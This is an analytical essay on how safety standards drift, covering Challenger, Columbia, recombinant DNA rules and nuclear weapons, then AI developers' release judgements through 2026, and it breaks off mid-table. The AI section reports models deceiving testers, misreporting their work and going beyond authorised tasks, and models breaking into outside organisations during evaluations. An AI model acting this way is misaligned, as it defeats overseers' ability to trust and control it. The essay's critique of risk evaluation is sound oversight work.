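Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each space shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Workers stacked each booster from four segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through one of these joints and destroyed the shuttle Challenger, killing its crew of seven.

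According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which loosened its grip on the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed, and the commission found no reply to either. Thiokol disputed the measurements. The two sides eventually agreed to settle the matter with a "referee" test, but they had not completed it by the time of the Challenger accident.

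In 1980, NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although it admitted in the same document that nobody could verify this once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal and reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The reclassification was correct given the evidence, but it changed very little. The shuttle's rules required such systems to survive a failure, so the joint needed a waiver, and NASA headquarters signed one a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who had approved the waiver as a programme manager, later testified that he had still expected the second ring to work most of the time.

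Meanwhile, engineers were finding damage when they took apart boosters recovered from the sea:

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded first rings in two joints | They accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
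| January 1985 | Gas had passed first rings, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the second had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The standard for flight moved from no damage, to damage below a calculated limit, and then to damage similar to what had happened before. The limit of 0.090 inches was only about 5% below what the laboratory test had shown to be tolerable. It also assumed that the first ring would seal, and when one didn't, the erosion was almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, agreed under questioning that the damage accepted for flight had increased as the actual damage did. He had joined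 the project in November 1982, after the first erosion, so the reviewers had changed too.

The system had changed too, and a test meant to show that the joints were safe was now making damage to them more likely. Before launch, workers checked the seals by pumping air between the rings, but the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the first nine flights, when the test pressure was 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, engineers found one damaged field joint (the kind that workers assembled at the launch site). After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half of the flights had damage to these joints. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

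As Mulloy used the term, a launch constraint required him to present the latest data at the next readiness review and explain why the shuttle could still fly. It did not stop flights until somebody fixed the problem. Mulloy imposed the constraint and also waived it. The Rogers Commission found that the officials in charge of the launch knew nothing about the constraint or its waivers.

In December 1985, a Marshall director wanted to clear old problems from the tracking system, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake. As a result of it, Challenger flew five days later without even a recorded waiver.

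### Proving the launch unsafe

On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. In Thiokol's tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

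Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. No safety representative took part in the teleconference, because nobody had thought to invite one, according to the Rogers Commission.

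Before earlier flights, Thiokol had been expected to show that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to him that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, because they hadn't failed before.

The engineers' case was stronger than it looked that night. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which showed no obvious pattern, and one objection was that gas had also leaked past a first ring on a flight at 75°F. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest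 would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly exaggerates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the evidence was still good reason to wait for a warmer day.

Mulloy had defended the earlier waivers by arguing that the damage was within NASA's experience. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so NASA had reason to refuse the launch even under this loosened standard.

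### What 24 successful flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and many people found that reassuring. By the earlier formula for clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record therefore excluded only failure rates above about 12%. A shuttle that failed on average once in 25 flights would have had a 38% chance of completing all 24. Each additional success also lowered the upper limit on the failure rate very little. The 24th lowered it from 12.2% to about 11.7%.

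Counting joints instead of flights does not change the limit per flight. Each flight had six field joints, so 144 joints had held. This lowers the limit to about 2% per joint, but with six joints at risk on every flight, the limit per flight is still about 12%. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so it is of little use for judging a launch in freezing weather.

Feynman called the process "a kind of Russian roulette", because NASA treated each flight that survived erosion as a reason to worry less about the next. In an appendix to the commission's report, he rejected the claim that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, he argued, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

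### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the waivers, which she had expected to violate NASA's rules, were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called what had happened the normalization of deviance. Engineers found something the design did not allow for, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They wrote down the reasons, and the next group started from that conclusion. Each step was small, and the people involved mostly believed they were doing careful engineering.

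This explains how conscientious people could approve a worsening joint for years, but it can make them sound more innocent than they were. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission's harsher verdict that managers knew or should have known the joints were dangerous, and failed to inform senior officials or act promptly. They broke at least one important rule. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and Marshall did not report the one on this joint.

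Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a similar failure in a field joint could be a "catastrophe of the highest order". That October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the effort to fix the seals with the word "HELP!". Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted that he had not told "the right people". Normalization describes the managers' view better than the views of these engineers, and the accident also depended on who had the power to decide.

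Vaughan's concept is also easiest to apply after an accident. Every complicated system has defects that people tolerate, and most of these never kill anyone. A study of one disaster can't show how often tolerating a defect leads to disaster. A repeated waiver is therefore a reason to look at the defect again, but it doesn't prove that anyone has been reckless.

### Foam before Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, but seventeen years later it lost Columbia after a similar history. The shuttle's external fuel tank was not supposed to shed any debris. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that workers had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers later said they would have struggled to clear that flight if they had known this would happen. In 1986, the shuttle programme's manager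 cited the tank's foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

Over the following years, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, because the shuttle kept coming home and workers could repair the tiles. NASA still did not fully understand why the tank lost foam on almost every flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle and hit a booster. Managers decided not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. They asked for a study instead, and later postponed its deadline until after Columbia's flight.

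About 82 seconds after Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam roughly two feet long came off the same area and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2013). Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. As before Challenger, the engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get the evidence for it.

Managers were also under intense pressure to deliver a part of the space station by a date that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called artificial. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's conclusion that "an absence of trend analysis" was among the failings that kept managers from reconsidering the risk before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. A chart of every foam strike since 1981 would have made it harder for managers to call the strikes routine,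 although it would not have predicted which one would be fatal.

### Genetic engineering after 1976

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee also relaxed its standards within a few years, but it had much better reasons. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health followed the committee's advice and issued rules that banned six kinds of experiment, including the transfer of genes for powerful toxins and the deliberate release of altered organisms. For other work, the rules set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. To meet the middle biological level, researchers had to show that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory's special conditions. Inserting random fragments of primate DNA into bacteria required either the highest physical level with the middle biological level, or the second-highest physical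 level with the highest biological level.

No such experiment had harmed anyone, and the committee had little evidence on whether one could. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on the strain. Volunteers who had swallowed large doses usually got rid of it within days. Researchers had also given it genes that help other strains cause disease, and it still didn't cause disease. The specialists concluded that inserted DNA would not make K-12 cause an epidemic. The following January, virologists meeting at Ascot in England judged that viral genes inside K-12 were generally no more dangerous than the virus they came from.

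Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the National Institutes of Health tested the danger directly. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. None of the mice caught polyoma from live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA, whether they swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them. The same viral DNA did cause infections once researchers cut it free from the DNA it was joined to, so the test could detect a danger. Some preparations containing two joined copies also infected mice, though much less readily than the virus itself.

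The government lowered many containment requirements at the end of 1978, and by 1980 most work with K-12 needed only the lowest level. In 1982, the government removed the remaining bans, but the committee rejected a proposal by the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the rules voluntary.

Critics thought the rules had been relaxed further than the evidence supported. The historian Susan Wright argued that the influential summary of the Falmouth meeting emphasised epidemics, on which the experts agreed, over less settled questions. These included whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in someone's gut, or harm a laboratory worker without starting an epidemic. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected that the infections from the joined copies showed a possible new route for the virus, which others had played down. The National Institutes of Health also funded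 much of the research it was regulating, and biologists were eager to get on with their work.

These were fair objections, especially to applying results from K-12 to other organisms. But the committee had evidence from experiments and observations that nobody had reviewed in 1976, and it relaxed the rules most for the strain that evidence covered. The members added from outside science included Sheldon Krimsky, a prominent critic, so it is hard to explain the later changes by a friendlier panel. Biologists have since done this work in thousands of laboratories without causing any known epidemic. That is far more experience than NASA had after 24 shuttle flights, although most of it came after the committee's decisions.

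### Weapons less safe than believed

New evidence can also show that an earlier approval was a mistake. In 1990, three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons for Congress. They found that some warheads already in service posed a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than experts had believed. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), attributes the change in assessment mainly to better computers.

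Weapon designers had long used two-dimensional models to predict what would happen if part of a warhead's explosive went off by accident. These models have to assume that the explosion is symmetrical, but in a real accident a fragment might hit one side of a warhead, or several fragments might hit it in different places. By the late 1980s, computers were more than a hundred times faster and had far more memory, so designers could calculate the explosion in three dimensions. They found that the older results had been inadequate and sometimes misleading, which meant that the evidence for the safety of existing weapons was weaker than anyone had known.

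Some of the bad news repeated concerns that people had been raising since 1974 about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. The missile lacked the modern arrangement of stronglinks and weaklinks, which engineers had developed in 1972. Stricter safety criteria dated from 1968, but adopting them had done little for weapons already in service. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the weapons in the stockpile had the modern arrangement, so nearly half did not meet the criteria.

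Before the Drell panel reported, the military had already modified some nuclear artillery shells and, in June 1990, taken the SRAM-A off alert after the concerns became public. The panel wanted the remaining weapons to get the modern electrical safety system, and every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft to have an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. It also proposed "red teams" to look for overlooked dangers and a joint advisory committee that would report directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. It wrote that in any dispute the burden should be on proving that a weapon was safe. No American nuclear weapon had produced an accidental nuclear yield, but the panel warned that a system's success, which may be partly luck, must not lead to complacency.

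The panel was more cautious about Trident II, a new submarine missile. Its warheads contain conventional explosive and sit around the third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate. In 1983, officials had judged the safety benefit of a less sensitive explosive too small to matter, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. Using it would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, losing about 10% of the missile's range, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. The panel asked for a review of whether to redesign the missile. It pointed out that the Cold War was ending and that arms control might soon reduce the number of warheads per missile anyway.

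The panel's criterion had changed as well as its evidence, because range and yield now had less military value. The panel said so openly, which let Congress consider each reason separately. The departments did set up a joint advisory committee, and the SRAM-A and the nuclear artillery left service in the early 1990s, though the end of the Cold War probably had more to do with this than the panel did. The Navy kept the Trident warhead with its conventional explosive.

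### Telling learning from drift

A panel can't rely on its members to notice that their standards have drifted, because their own judgement has shifted with those standards. Five checks would make this drift easier to see.

A panel that changes its criterion can keep the old one beside the new one and report the result under both. If NASA had kept "no hot gas touches the rings" on its readiness forms, the boosters would have failed that requirement before every flight from 1984 onwards. Managers could still have approved the launches, but they would have had to explain why the requirement no longer mattered.

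The panel should also re-rate old cases blind. Its members receive files from several years ago, with the decision and everything that happened later removed, and grade them as if they were new. Reviewers often disagree, so a few different grades don't prove anything. Without drift, though, the changes should go in both directions. Suppose a panel re-rates 20 cases and changes eight grades, seven of them to a more lenient one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of seven or more lenient ones would be

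(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9/256 ≈ 3.5%

The panel should then ask what its members know that their predecessors didn't. If they can name something, they may have learned something. Famous cases are useless for this exercise because the members already know how they ended.

Counting waivers takes less work. A panel can record how often it has waived each requirement and send the third consecutive waiver of the same requirement to somebody more senior. The total number of waivers is less useful, because it also rises when there is more work to review. People can reduce the count by rewriting the requirement, or by closing the problem as Thiokol did, so the panel should check the count against the old criteria.

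Every waiver needs an expiry date, but an expiry date alone isn't enough. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered only one flight, and he granted another for the next. Renewing a waiver should take at least as much evidence as granting it did.

The most important check is to require the panel to name a new fact each time it relaxes a rule. For example, researchers may have tested the virus in mice, or engineers may have replaced the seal. A successful last flight is not enough, because it is only one more successful trial, and the panel can calculate how little that adds. The panel should also record which cases the fact covers, so that a result about one strain of bacteria doesn't loosen the rules for all of them.

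If a panel can tighten its rules on a suspicion but needs new evidence to relax them, its rules could only get stricter over time. This is a serious objection, because unnecessary precautions cost money and delay useful work. The best answer is to pay for tests that could justify relaxing a rule, as the National Institutes of Health did with the polyoma experiment. The panel should agree beforehand which results would justify relaxing the rule and which would mean keeping it.

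## AI release judgements from 2023 to 2026

AI developers review new models every few months, so their standards can shift much faster than the shuttle programme's did. Their record is also harder to interpret, because the models improve while the companies are rewriting the rules. These are the main decisions since GPT-4:

| Date and model | Body | Word for the risk | Evidence given | Decision | What happened next |
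|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022: early GPT-4 in Bing | Microsoft | None published | None published | Test on users in India without the joint safety board's approval | Microsoft denied it in 2024, then confirmed it |
| August 2024: GPT-4o | OpenAI | "Medium" | Its writing changed opinions more than human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons | Keep the model on sale | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 |
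| May 2025: Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Threshold not ruled out | A trial in which the model helped people plan a biological attack | Release with stronger safeguards | A pilot risk report rated the misalignment risk "very low" |
| July 2025: ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | "High", as a precaution | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm | Release with stronger safeguards | GPT-5 got the same treatment in August |
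| November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Threshold not crossed | Borderline test scores and a survey of 18 staff | Release | Anthropic promised a risk report for each stronger frontier model |
| February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | "Very low but not negligible" | Tests, monitoring and a survey of 16 staff | Release | Outside reviewers called part of the evidence inadequate |
| July 2026: Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | "Very low" | Comparison with an earlier model | Release | Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August |
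| August 2026: GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Internal cybersecurity tests | Pause some of the work | OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September |
| September 2026: GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | "Critical" | Further assessment of its cyber abilities | Restricted release | OpenAI shelved the successor |
| September 2026: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | "Low" | Tests, and incidents involving earlier models | Release | Claude Opus 5.5 got the same rating |
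| September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Below "the bar" | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Shelve the October release | Training of the most capable models was already on hold |
| 30 November 2026: new advanced models | Anthropic | None given | Concern that safety work was falling behind | Pause general releases and delay training | Anthropic will review its progress in January |

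### From GPT-4 to the first precautionary ratings

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft's spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. There is no public evidence that the safety board would have refused permission, but a review process doesn't work if a company can bypass it and the people responsible find out only by chance.

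By 2025, developers had begun to treat uncertainty about a model's risks as a reason for stronger safeguards. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against theft and misuse, although it had not determined that the model needed them. In a trial, people who used the model to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive but could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for these protections. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, as High for biological and chemical risks while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence.

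These were good decisions, and they cost the companies fairly little because both could still sell their models with extra filters. Withholding a model entirely as a precaution costs a developer much more, and that choice didn't come up in public until 2026.

### Astra, its successor and Anthropic's pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Constantin reported that, from the same day, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra that involved tools. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI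 moved from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" because of new test results or because it had become more cautious about the results it already had.

OpenAI made a stricter decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user.

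OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either fault, so OpenAI must have used some other standard when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't check how far the model fell short of that standard or whether earlier models would have met it. OpenAI probably still deserves credit for the decision, because it gave up a launch planned for the following month over behaviour that no published rule required it to act on.

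On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

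Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so the pause was costly. But the announcement is hard to assess as a safety judgement because Amodei did not name a finding that led to the pause or a condition that would end it.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has had particular trouble judging whether its models can do AI research on their own. In 2025 its threshold was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had planned to rule this out with standard tests, on which a model was clearly safe if it scored below certain levels, but Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, published with the release to describe its tests and safeguards, relies partly on a survey instead.

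Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Opus 4.5 in its programming tool, Claude Code. None thought that the model could do the entry-level job. Anthropic's own reasons were that the model would struggle to stay on course for several weeks, investigate problems and work with colleagues. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of similar employees, up to 15% of such employees could still disagree, according to the exact formula for clean runs. The sample was not random, however, and the survey measured opinions of the model, which may differ from what it can do.

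Anthropic also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. It would then comply with its policy even if it misjudged a model close to the threshold. This was a sensible response to a criterion that nobody could apply confidently, because Anthropic could write extra reports instead of making a difficult judgement.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey of 16 employees that Anthropic ran for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the survey questions and some unpublished evidence. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

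Five of the 16 chose a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them by direct message. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had on reflection become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

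The survey's worst fault was probably its answer scale, on which an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. The result could not support calling a risk "very low", because it would have been just as unanimous and reassuring if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic queried only the answers that implied more danger. It was reasonable to ask respondents what they meant, since people misread surveys. But these conversations could change a yes to a no, but could not correct a mistaken no. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 respondents again in writing, with the threshold spelled out. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Outsiders could raise the objection only because Anthropic had disclosed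 the five original answers in the model's system card.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They could see from the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model needed the next safety level. The key table was for abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also doubts that employees can judge the effect of AI on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff overestimate AI in the same way, a "no" from them is more reassuring. The wording and the follow-up make it less reassuring. Nobody knows which effect is larger, which is a good reason to put little weight on the count.

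Anthropic's later evidence has the same problem. In April 2026, the company asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The average answer was about four times, yet the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR suspects the staff figure was too high. In its own larger survey, METR (2026) asked about the speed and the value of work separately, because people with AI often do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time, so their output can grow more than its value.

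By September, Anthropic had stopped running its older automated research tests on new models because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 instead gives most weight to staff's daily experience that the model was not close to replacing them, but doesn't state how many held this view. A newly added test is more promising because reviewers can check the result without relying on staff's opinions of the model. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

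thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was breaking down. That seems fair. Opus 4.6 very probably could not do a researcher's job, and the survey was still a poor way to establish it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In its pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called this risk very low but not completely negligible. It described the risk for Opus 4.6 in almost the same words.

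The wording of these judgements became harder to follow in 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) described catastrophic risks from Opus 4.8 as "low", but this description covered weapons and automated research as well as misalignment. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, listed the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June.

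Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) argues mainly by comparison. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated very low risk, and testers had found no new worrying tendencies. The full rating, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The category was evidently too broad, since Anthropic had to explain that the risk had risen within it. With this method, a mistake about Fable 5 would also carry over to Opus 5, just as a medical device can share the faults of the one it resembles.

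On 30 July, after a review of 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Its August risk report raised the misalignment risk to "low". The Mythos 5.1 card attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in such evaluations. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is also rated "low", but the increase came before its release and should not be attributed to it.

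The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so the company was mostly reassessing systems it already had. That makes this the clearest case in the AI record of new evidence changing a judgement. The case is imperfect because the report also covered an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of covert ability, scoring 1.6 to 2.1 times as high in one of them. Anthropic did not think this raised the risk any further.

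Some of the incidents dated back to April, so the evidence was already in Anthropic's records when it rated Opus 5's risk "very low", though the published documents don't make clear when anyone noticed it. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 despite the higher rating. It deserves credit for raising the rating, but a reader can't tell how much more likely "low" is than "very low", or which rating would have prevented a release.

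### METR's review of the February risk report

METR began its formal review of the section on automated research on 6 March 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May. The reviewers judged the reasoning behind each claim separately from the claim itself:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
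|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
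| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

More panels should judge whether an argument is sound separately from whether its conclusion is right. When a bad argument reaches the right conclusion, a reviewer who can only approve or reject has to hide one of those two findings.

METR had two main objections besides the survey. The first was that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was likely but lacked the expertise to check it in biology or cybersecurity. The second was that Anthropic concentrated on full automation, when progress could still become dangerously fast if models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

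METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field. Months of use are good evidence because many people would have liked the model to do their research for them. But nobody had that evidence in February. By METR's standard, Anthropic had reached the right conclusion but had not yet published an adequate case for it.

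The review led to some corrections. METR (2026) published its original assessment, in which it criticised Anthropic for counting the missing survey answer as a no. It also published an updated version, in which it dropped the criticism because Anthropic was expected to fix the text. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the reviewers changed. It also keeps a record of the original defect, which reviews commonly lose once the applicant repairs the document.

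METR's independence had limits. Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not do so or ask for any redactions. METR wants to limit developers' control over publication to redactions. It came closer to this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, none of whom had the right to approve the published report. The terms also vary between reviews of a single company. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, but in reviewing the automated research section it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out unpublished evidence.

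METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days before its release in September. The model did very well on a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell short of experts on open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR did not claim to check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

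By November, according to KTVU, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and that AI itself was much of the reason. This is close to a threshold in Anthropic's own rules, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. METR's estimate covers only one kind of task and doesn't attribute the whole gain to AI, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it does mean that the next decision on it will be close.

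### Changes in rules and reviewers

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and could release a model only if the rating was Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version removed the two lower levels and stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI decided to handle through its rules for users and its monitoring of misuse. Reviewers now had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk, instead of rating the model again with its safeguards. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical.

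In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, the company narrowed the security it required at AI Safety Level 3. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the standard no longer covered theft by many employees who already had access to systems that handle the models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

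The threshold for AI research also changed. By September 2026, a model met it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Replacing everyone is far harder than replacing one junior researcher, which is what Anthropic had asked its staff about Opus 4.6. The finding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace everyone therefore doesn't show whether it could replace a junior researcher.

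Companies can also reorganise their reviewers. Whether OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team is disputed, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, both sides agree that separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to Jain. Constantin worried that no single team saw all the risks together any more. Although Jain oversees all three areas, one executive with many other duties is a weak substitute for a team whose main job is to compare the risks.

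The table sorts these shifts by cause, which for AI is often a guess:

| Shift | What changed | What the public record doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
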